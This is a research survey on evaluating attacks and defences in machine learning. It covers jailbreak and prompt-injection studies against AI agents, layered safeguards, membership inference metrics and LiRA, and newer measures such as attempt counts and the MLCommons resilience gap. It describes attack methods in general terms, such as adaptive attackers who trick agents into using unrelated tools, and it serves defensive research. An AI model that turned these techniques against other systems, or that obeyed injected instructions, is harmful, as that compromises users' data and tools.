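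Machine unlearning has become harder to define. It once meant removing the influence of a single training example, so that the model behaved as if it had never seen that example. That goal is precise, and exact methods exist. Researchers now want a language model to forget a whole subject, such as biological weapons, while remaining good at biology, but nobody can say exactly where one subject ends and the other begins.

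Defenders also face stronger attackers. Some researchers try to build models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. Such an attacker can change the model's parameters as well as its input, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as input values. Without a formal statement of what the defence must prevent, developers fall back on training against known attacks.

Evaluation is difficult even when it is clear whether an attack succeeded. In a prompt injection test, a program can check whether the agent sent the attacker's email, so no judge has to decide what counts as harmful. But the test needs a realistic environment with working tools, and new tasks take a lot of work to build. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so someone who repeats an experiment a few months later may be attacking a different system.

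Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they want narrow, formal problems like the norm ball. They argue that researchers who can't solve these have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

### Is the field making no progress?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own argument, including that the problems are harder because researchers are finally studying the right ones. Researchers could have defined a narrower jailbreak problem, for example by allowing the attacker to add only a few words, but they chose to study attackers who can write anything. Rando and colleagues largely concede this. Schwinn and colleagues, who also favour narrow problems, admit that these can miss important weaknesses. For example, people rather than automated attacks discovered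 that simple rewording got past the safeguards of most leading models.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can often get forbidden knowledge through a series of questions that each look harmless. This makes it hard to define what counts as giving a forbidden answer, and harder to test whether a chatbot does so.

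Optimists also point out that each generation of models is harder to attack than the last. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true of typical attacks but see little improvement in the worst case. Newer evidence partly supports the optimists. Kurakin and colleagues ran their strongest attacker against several generations of Gemini, and it defeated Gemini 3.6 Flash in nearly every scenario but Gemini 4 Argon in only a minority. This is progress against a strong adaptive attacker, so "not making any progress" is too sweeping, but the newer model still isn't secure because an attacker needs only one scenario that still works.

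### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that attackers can eventually break may still be worth having if it makes them work harder. Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it added for attackers. They don't consider a system secure if a day of rented computing is enough to break it.

Figures from Nasr and colleagues still give some idea of how much work the defences add for an attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 tries without a defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios in which PIGuard blocked every try. The extra tries matter if each failure can alert someone, but much less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same agent. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against careless or unskilled attackers.

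### Several defences at once

Companies rarely rely on a single defence. They may train the model to resist attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But an adaptive attacker keeps the attacks that pass all three, and layers trained on the same known attacks are likely to miss the same new ones.

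The evidence on layered defences is mixed. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) are trying to build a standard strong attack for jailbreak research, and their attack did considerably better than earlier ones against Circuit Breakers combined with a separate detector. But Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for classifiers that check both the request and the answer. They think text gives such classifiers an advantage over image detectors, because a harmful answer has a meaning that a classifier can recognise.

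Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users, but worry that outsiders can't test them properly because they are too complex and too little about them is public. The main evidence that the layers work would then be the company's own claims.

Some defence layers don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to keep secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is a favourable case for a filter, because a programmer knows in advance which secrets to look for, while nobody can list every harmful answer.

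For agents, the equivalent is a program outside the model that decides which actions to allow, whatever the model has read. If a user asks for a summary of their email, for example, the program can block payments. Several such systems have excellent reported results on AgentDojo. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that most of this evidence again comes from static attacks. They tested one of the systems, Progent, on a small open model. It reduced the ASR of the static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one handwritten attack template, and they say a stronger, optimised attack has yet to be tested.

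## Which changes of metric redirected research, and which did not?

It is easier to notice that a metric is misleading than to get people to stop using it. AutoAttack changed how researchers tested image defences. StrongREJECT gave jailbreak researchers a stricter way to score responses, but they still use many different judges. The best-documented change was in privacy research, a neighbouring branch of adversarial machine learning.

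### Who was in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a particular record tries to find out whether a model's training data included it. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Developers also run these attacks on their own models to check how much the models leak.

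For years, many papers scored membership inference attacks by balanced accuracy. The tester runs the attack on equal numbers of members (records from the training data) and non-members, and measures how often it guesses correctly. Random guessing scores 50%.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that average accuracy hides what an attacker cares about. In a version of their example, there are 20,000 people, half of them members. Attack A knows the status of 20 people for certain and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, which gives it the same average accuracy as Attack A.

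| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, on average | 20 + 9,990 = 10,010 | 10,010 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| Members it can name with certainty | 10 | 0 |

Attacks A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but A exposes ten people, assuming half of its 20 are members, while B is practically useless.

The replacement uses two rates:

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{\text{members flagged}}{\text{all members}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{non-members flagged}}{\text{all non-members}}$$

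Most attacks give each record a score and flag it as a member if the score exceeds a threshold the tester chooses. Carlini and colleagues set this threshold so high that the attack flags only 0.1% of non-members, or even 0.001%, and report the share of members it still flags. If no false positives are allowed, attack A finds 0.1% of members and attack B finds none.

The same problem appeared in a real attack, which labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 network, this attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but only 48% of the images it rated most likely to be members, the 1% with the lowest loss, were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could identify images that were not in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

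Some papers instead reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. AUC averages over every threshold, including those at which an attack wrongly flags more than half of the non-members.

### A stronger attack and a new ranking

Carlini and colleagues introduced a new attack together with the new metric. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) allows for the fact that some images are easy to classify even for a network that has never seen them. It works like this:

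1. Train many networks similar to the target, called shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Record how confident each shadow model is in the record's correct label, and convert the confidence $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$. The converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
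4. Compute the target model's value and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

Suppose the target's value is 5.5 and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. For an unusual image, shadow models might average 6 if they trained on it and 2 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{-0.5^2/2} / e^{-3.5^2/2} = e^6 \approx 400$, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy image, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, and the same value of 5.5 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. An attack based on loss alone can't distinguish these two cases.

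Carlini and colleagues then tested older attacks under the new metric. These are their results on CIFAR-10, ordered by the old metric except for LiRA:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models and a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate thresholds for each category | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Loss alone | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Change in loss when noise is added | 59.4% | 0.0% |
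| Loss adjusted for difficulty, models without the record only | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| Loss adjusted for difficulty | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three older attacks with the lowest balanced accuracy found the most members, and the same was true on CIFAR-100. The attack that targets unusual records makes no confident guesses about other records, so its balanced accuracy was bound to be low. Researchers who used balanced accuracy to decide which attack to improve would have chosen one that found hardly any members.

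People who propose a metric and a method together may favour a metric that suits the method. But LiRA also had the highest balanced accuracy on both image datasets, so even researchers who preferred that older metric had a reason to use LiRA.

### Evidence that researchers switched

Microsoft launched a membership inference competition in November 2022. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition*, the organisers ranked attacks by their true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, and also reported AUC and accuracy. They received 509 entries from 58 participants. The winner of all four tracks had adapted LiRA.

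In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote that many recent papers had adopted the new metric. *SoK* (2024), a study of fine-tuned language models, called it the established way to see whether an attack identifies members confidently. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUC as a supplement. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (March 2026) described a consensus. They reviewed 13 influential attacks. The three oldest for which they could work out false-positive rates had rates between 3% and 99%. LiRA and two later attacks had rates of 0.1% or lower.

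Researchers also changed what they built, which is better evidence of influence than an extra column in a results table. *ImpMIA* (2025) presents an attack with an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, the same as an existing method, so it would show no improvement on that dataset under the old metric. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, however, it finds 2.76% of members, compared with 0.11% for the older method. The attack is designed to concentrate on the records that matter at such low rates.

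Another example is *OSLO*, a 2024 attack on models that return only a label, without a confidence score. Earlier attacks of this kind needed about 6,000 queries per record and still produced more false positives. *OSLO* uses one query, and the paper compares it with earlier attacks at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) goes further by guaranteeing a limit on the expected share of flagged records that are non-members.

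The switch from AUC to the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is incomplete. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) still measures success by AUC. *AudioTrace* (November 2026) adds the true-positive rate, but at 5% false positives, fifty times the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues suggested. Small test sets probably explain some of this. *AudioTrace* has 645 non-member recordings, so 0.1% of them is less than one recording. Microsoft's competition had only 200 test records per model.

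### What the new metric can distort

A true-positive rate is still an average over a group of people. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence they call "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. That person gets no privacy. But in a test with 50,000 records, the expected true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence looks almost perfect, and it looks even better when more people are added to the test.

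They recommend measuring the attack's success only on the most vulnerable records, which they simulate by adding unusual records to the training data. When they tested five published defences this way, with attacks adapted to each defence, the leakage was about ten times what the standard evaluation had shown, and the ranking of the defences changed completely. Weak attacks had made these defences look more effective than they were, as had happened with many image defences. None of the five did as well as a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise.

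The new metric also ignores how rare members are. Carlini and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because testers seldom know the true share. But an attacker who flags someone wants to know whether the accusation is right. On a dataset of shopping records, LiRA finds 4.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose the attacker tests 100,000 people:

| Share who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are right |
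|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,050 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 410 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 41 | 99 | 29% |

Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% of an attack's accusations of membership to be correct when 10% of people are members. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset in their review met that standard, though some of the others lacked the figures needed to check.

Choosing the threshold is also harder for a real attacker than for a tester. Testers often set it using the target model's own training data, which the attacker is trying to discover. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) instead set it using shadow models, and trained the target with common methods against overfitting. LiRA became much weaker, and its positive results were often less reliable. The records it flagged also varied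 considerably between training runs, so a developer who protected only those records might protect the wrong ones.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a badly chosen test set. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that some attacks appeared to succeed because members and non-members came from different periods, so an attack could score well by recognising the date of a text. The study of audio models found a clearer case. On a standard collection of recorded speech, an attack had an AUC of 93.8 out of 100, while a classifier that did not query the model reached 99.8 using only the sound of the recordings.

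### The same criticism a year and a half earlier

Rezaei and Liu (2020) had raised the problem before Carlini and colleagues, complaining in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that papers left out the false-positive rate. They reproduced an attack on a CIFAR-100 network and found that it was 87.74% accurate but wrongly flagged 65% of non-members as members. Its accuracy looked good because the test contained five members for every non-member, so calling everyone a member would be right 83% of the time.

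Rezaei and Liu published their code and asked others to report false positives. In the same month, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reported how often an attack was right when it labelled a record a member, including when members were rare. But in December 2021 Carlini and colleagues still listed many papers that relied on averages. Later papers that measured attacks at a low false-positive rate usually credit Carlini's group for the metric.

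I think the main difference was what other researchers could do with the result. Rezaei and Liu concluded that reliable membership inference was very difficult, which gave attack designers little to build on. Carlini and colleagues showed that most older attacks failed and supplied one that worked about ten times as often at low false-positive rates. Anyone who wanted to beat it had to report the same metric. The 2020 papers may still have made people more willing to accept the argument when they met it again.

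### A contest with birds and bicycles

Image researchers had already tried a more radical change. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, instead of a slightly altered test image. The team came mostly from Google and included Ian Goodfellow.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues chose it because people can do it reliably, and ordinary networks can do it perfectly on ordinary test images. They kept only pictures that every human judge found obvious. A defence could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer, and the rules were strict:

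- The defence had to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images without a single mistake, so that it couldn't win by declining everything.
- Attackers received the complete defence, including its code and parameters.
- An attack succeeded if all the judges agreed that the image showed one of the two objects and the defence confidently named the other.
- One such image was enough to break a defence. The first to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

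These rules avoided several problems with the norm ball. People labelled each attack after seeing it, so nobody had to assume that an altered picture kept its original label. Attackers could use crude methods. The organisers would publish successful attacks, and every new defence had to withstand all those already published.

Before the contest, the organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that moved or rotated the image. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries and promised an up-to-date leaderboard. The contest would begin only after someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up attacks. One of Google's baseline networks, from October 2018, scored 98.8% on ordinary images and as little as 2.5% under attack.

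The contest apparently never reached its second phase. The project's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still describes the warm-up as under way. Good First Issue's listing of the project, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, shows no code updates since September 2020.

The scoring rule probably put defenders off. A researcher who raises robust accuracy by one point has a result to publish, but in the contest, a defence that an attacker could fool with one picture in a million would fail just like one that anyone could fool at once. The warm-up was another obstacle, because the new contest could not start until defenders had solved problems like those they already had. Human judges also cost money, and attackers would have had to wait up to a week for a verdict. The organisers may simply have moved on to other work, and nobody seems to have published an explanation.

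Some of these ideas became normal in research on language models, where attackers may write anything and a judge decides whether they have succeeded. I know of no evidence that the contest caused this. Such a competition is also much easier to run with chatbots, because people can write attacks in ordinary language. In the prompt injection competition that Nasr's team held in 2025, nobody had to beat a set of fixed attacks before the event could begin.

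### Counting attempts

Evaluators of language models are now trying several replacements for a single attack success rate. Some developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, show how often attacks succeeded within a given number of attempts. Readers can then tell a one-shot rate from a best-of-K rate, as long as they know what counts as an attempt and whether the attacker adapted between attempts.

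Kurakin and colleagues measured attempts in their prompt injection study of November 2026. They report the share of scenarios in which a model has resisted the first $k$ adaptive attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an agent use an unrelated tool. For example, an assistant that has just booked a tutoring session might be tricked into recording someone's blood pressure. The attacker consists of 16 cooperating agents with 20 attempts each, or 320 in total. When Gemini 4 Argon powered these agents, the results were:

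| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

For Gemini 4 Argon, the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 34 between 150 and 320 attempts. It was still rising steeply when testing stopped, so resistance can't be assumed to stay at 66% with more attempts.

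The budget of 320 attempts excludes the earlier runs against an older Gemini model that gave the agents their starting list of successful strategies. Learning during the test helped even more than that list. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker with a fixed list still hadn't succeeded after 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios. The share was only 5% for an attacker that started with an empty list and added each success to it. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon come from tests with the fixed list, so an attacker that learned from one scenario to the next might do better against it too.

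The choice of goals could distort the results in the other direction. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether a model follows hidden instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might record an unwanted blood pressure reading but refuse to empty a bank account. The researchers reply that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful action. They also switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so the figures apply to the models alone, not the products people use.

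### Counting hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and some developers' bounty programmes measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for a whole range of harmful requests. This measure of human effort is easier to relate to the resources a real attacker would need than a percentage is.

But adding up hours treats a beginner's hour the same as a leading expert's. Suppose participants spend 3,000 hours in total and find no universal jailbreak. If each hour had the same small chance of success, one could be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average, because participants would probably have succeeded if the average were shorter. If only 100 of those hours came from people with the necessary skill, the same reasoning shows only that skilled people need at least about 33 hours on average.

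The figure can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because the next attacker then needs only minutes. Many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak, since an answer to a single question may be enough.

Human effort may also become a poor measure of security as automated attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a large public competition with human attackers succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But their automated attacker broke a third of the scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon. The two tests use different tasks, and the human attacks were not designed for the newer models, so the percentages don't measure how much better the automated attacker was. They do show that a model can appear nearly secure when tested on existing human attacks and still be vulnerable to an automated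 attacker that adapts.

### Comparing each model with itself

The main score in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, is the difference between a model's results with and without jailbreaks:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe responses without attack} - \text{safe responses under attack}$$

The benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points over eight models, but about 21 points over the three smallest. If all eight count equally, the five larger models must average about zero.

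Comparing a model with itself removes one kind of judging error. With the judge's hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$ from the earlier formula for measured ASR, the measured gap is

$$(h - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

False alarms that raise both rates equally cancel out, which is useful here because the MLCommons team found that its automated judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. This cancellation works only if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions. Jailbreaks often produce stories or coded text that may confuse a judge, and the team had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a judging problem.

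A small gap can also make an unsafe model look good. Suppose one model gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 12% of attacked ones, while another gives them to 30% and 35%. The second has half the gap but is nearly three times as likely to give an unsafe response under attack. A developer could reduce the gap by making the model less safe on plain requests. The MLCommons team therefore treats safety without attack and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

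The team keeps its attack prompts secret to limit misuse and to stop developers from training against them. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence, but other researchers can't run the same test on a new defence.

### Which conditions went with uptake?

Four of the changes are old enough to compare:

| Change | Cost of using the metric | Public code | Reversed rankings | Early use by organisers | Uptake |
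|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 2020 | Moderate | Yes | Yes | RobustBench | Wide |
| Low false-positive rate, 2021 | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Microsoft's competition | Wide |
| Reporting false positives, 2020 | Almost none | Yes | No | None known | Limited |
| Unrestricted contest, 2018 | High | Yes | No | Its own organisers | Almost none |

Public code doesn't separate the successes from the failures, since all four had it. It may be necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough.

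Being easy to compute helped a metric but wasn't enough either. Researchers who already have an attack's scores can calculate the true-positive rate at any threshold with almost no extra computation, but the false-positive rate that Rezaei and Liu wanted them to report was just as easy to calculate. LiRA takes much more computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their tests, which takes about 26 hours for CIFAR-10 at six minutes per model. Microsoft gave its contestants ready-made shadow models so that they wouldn't have to train their own. Researchers seem willing to do the extra computation for a strong attack if the metric is easy to add to a paper.

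Reversed rankings best fit the pattern of which metric changes redirected research. When a new metric reverses a ranking, researchers see that the old one led them to the wrong methods, and those behind underrated methods have a reason to prefer the new one. But StrongREJECT also reversed rankings and did not become the single standard for jailbreaks. Aerni and colleagues' proposal to test the most vulnerable records reversed a ranking too, yet papers such as *ImpMIA* and *LeakBoost* still emphasise the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates. However, those papers propose attacks, whereas Aerni and colleagues' method is mainly for testing defences.

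Organisers can make a metric matter immediately by ranking entries with it, as RobustBench and Microsoft did. Reviewers' influence is harder to tell, because papers that report results at a low false-positive rate don't show whether reviewers demanded this or authors chose it. Organisers may also prefer metrics that are already becoming popular, in which case their support is partly a result of that popularity.

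Four cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, especially since several conditions were present together in both successes. Both successes also came with a strong attack that other researchers could run themselves. The newer measures for language models mostly lack one. MLCommons withholds its attacks, expert hours are expensive, and a count of attempts means little unless every model faces an equally capable attacker.
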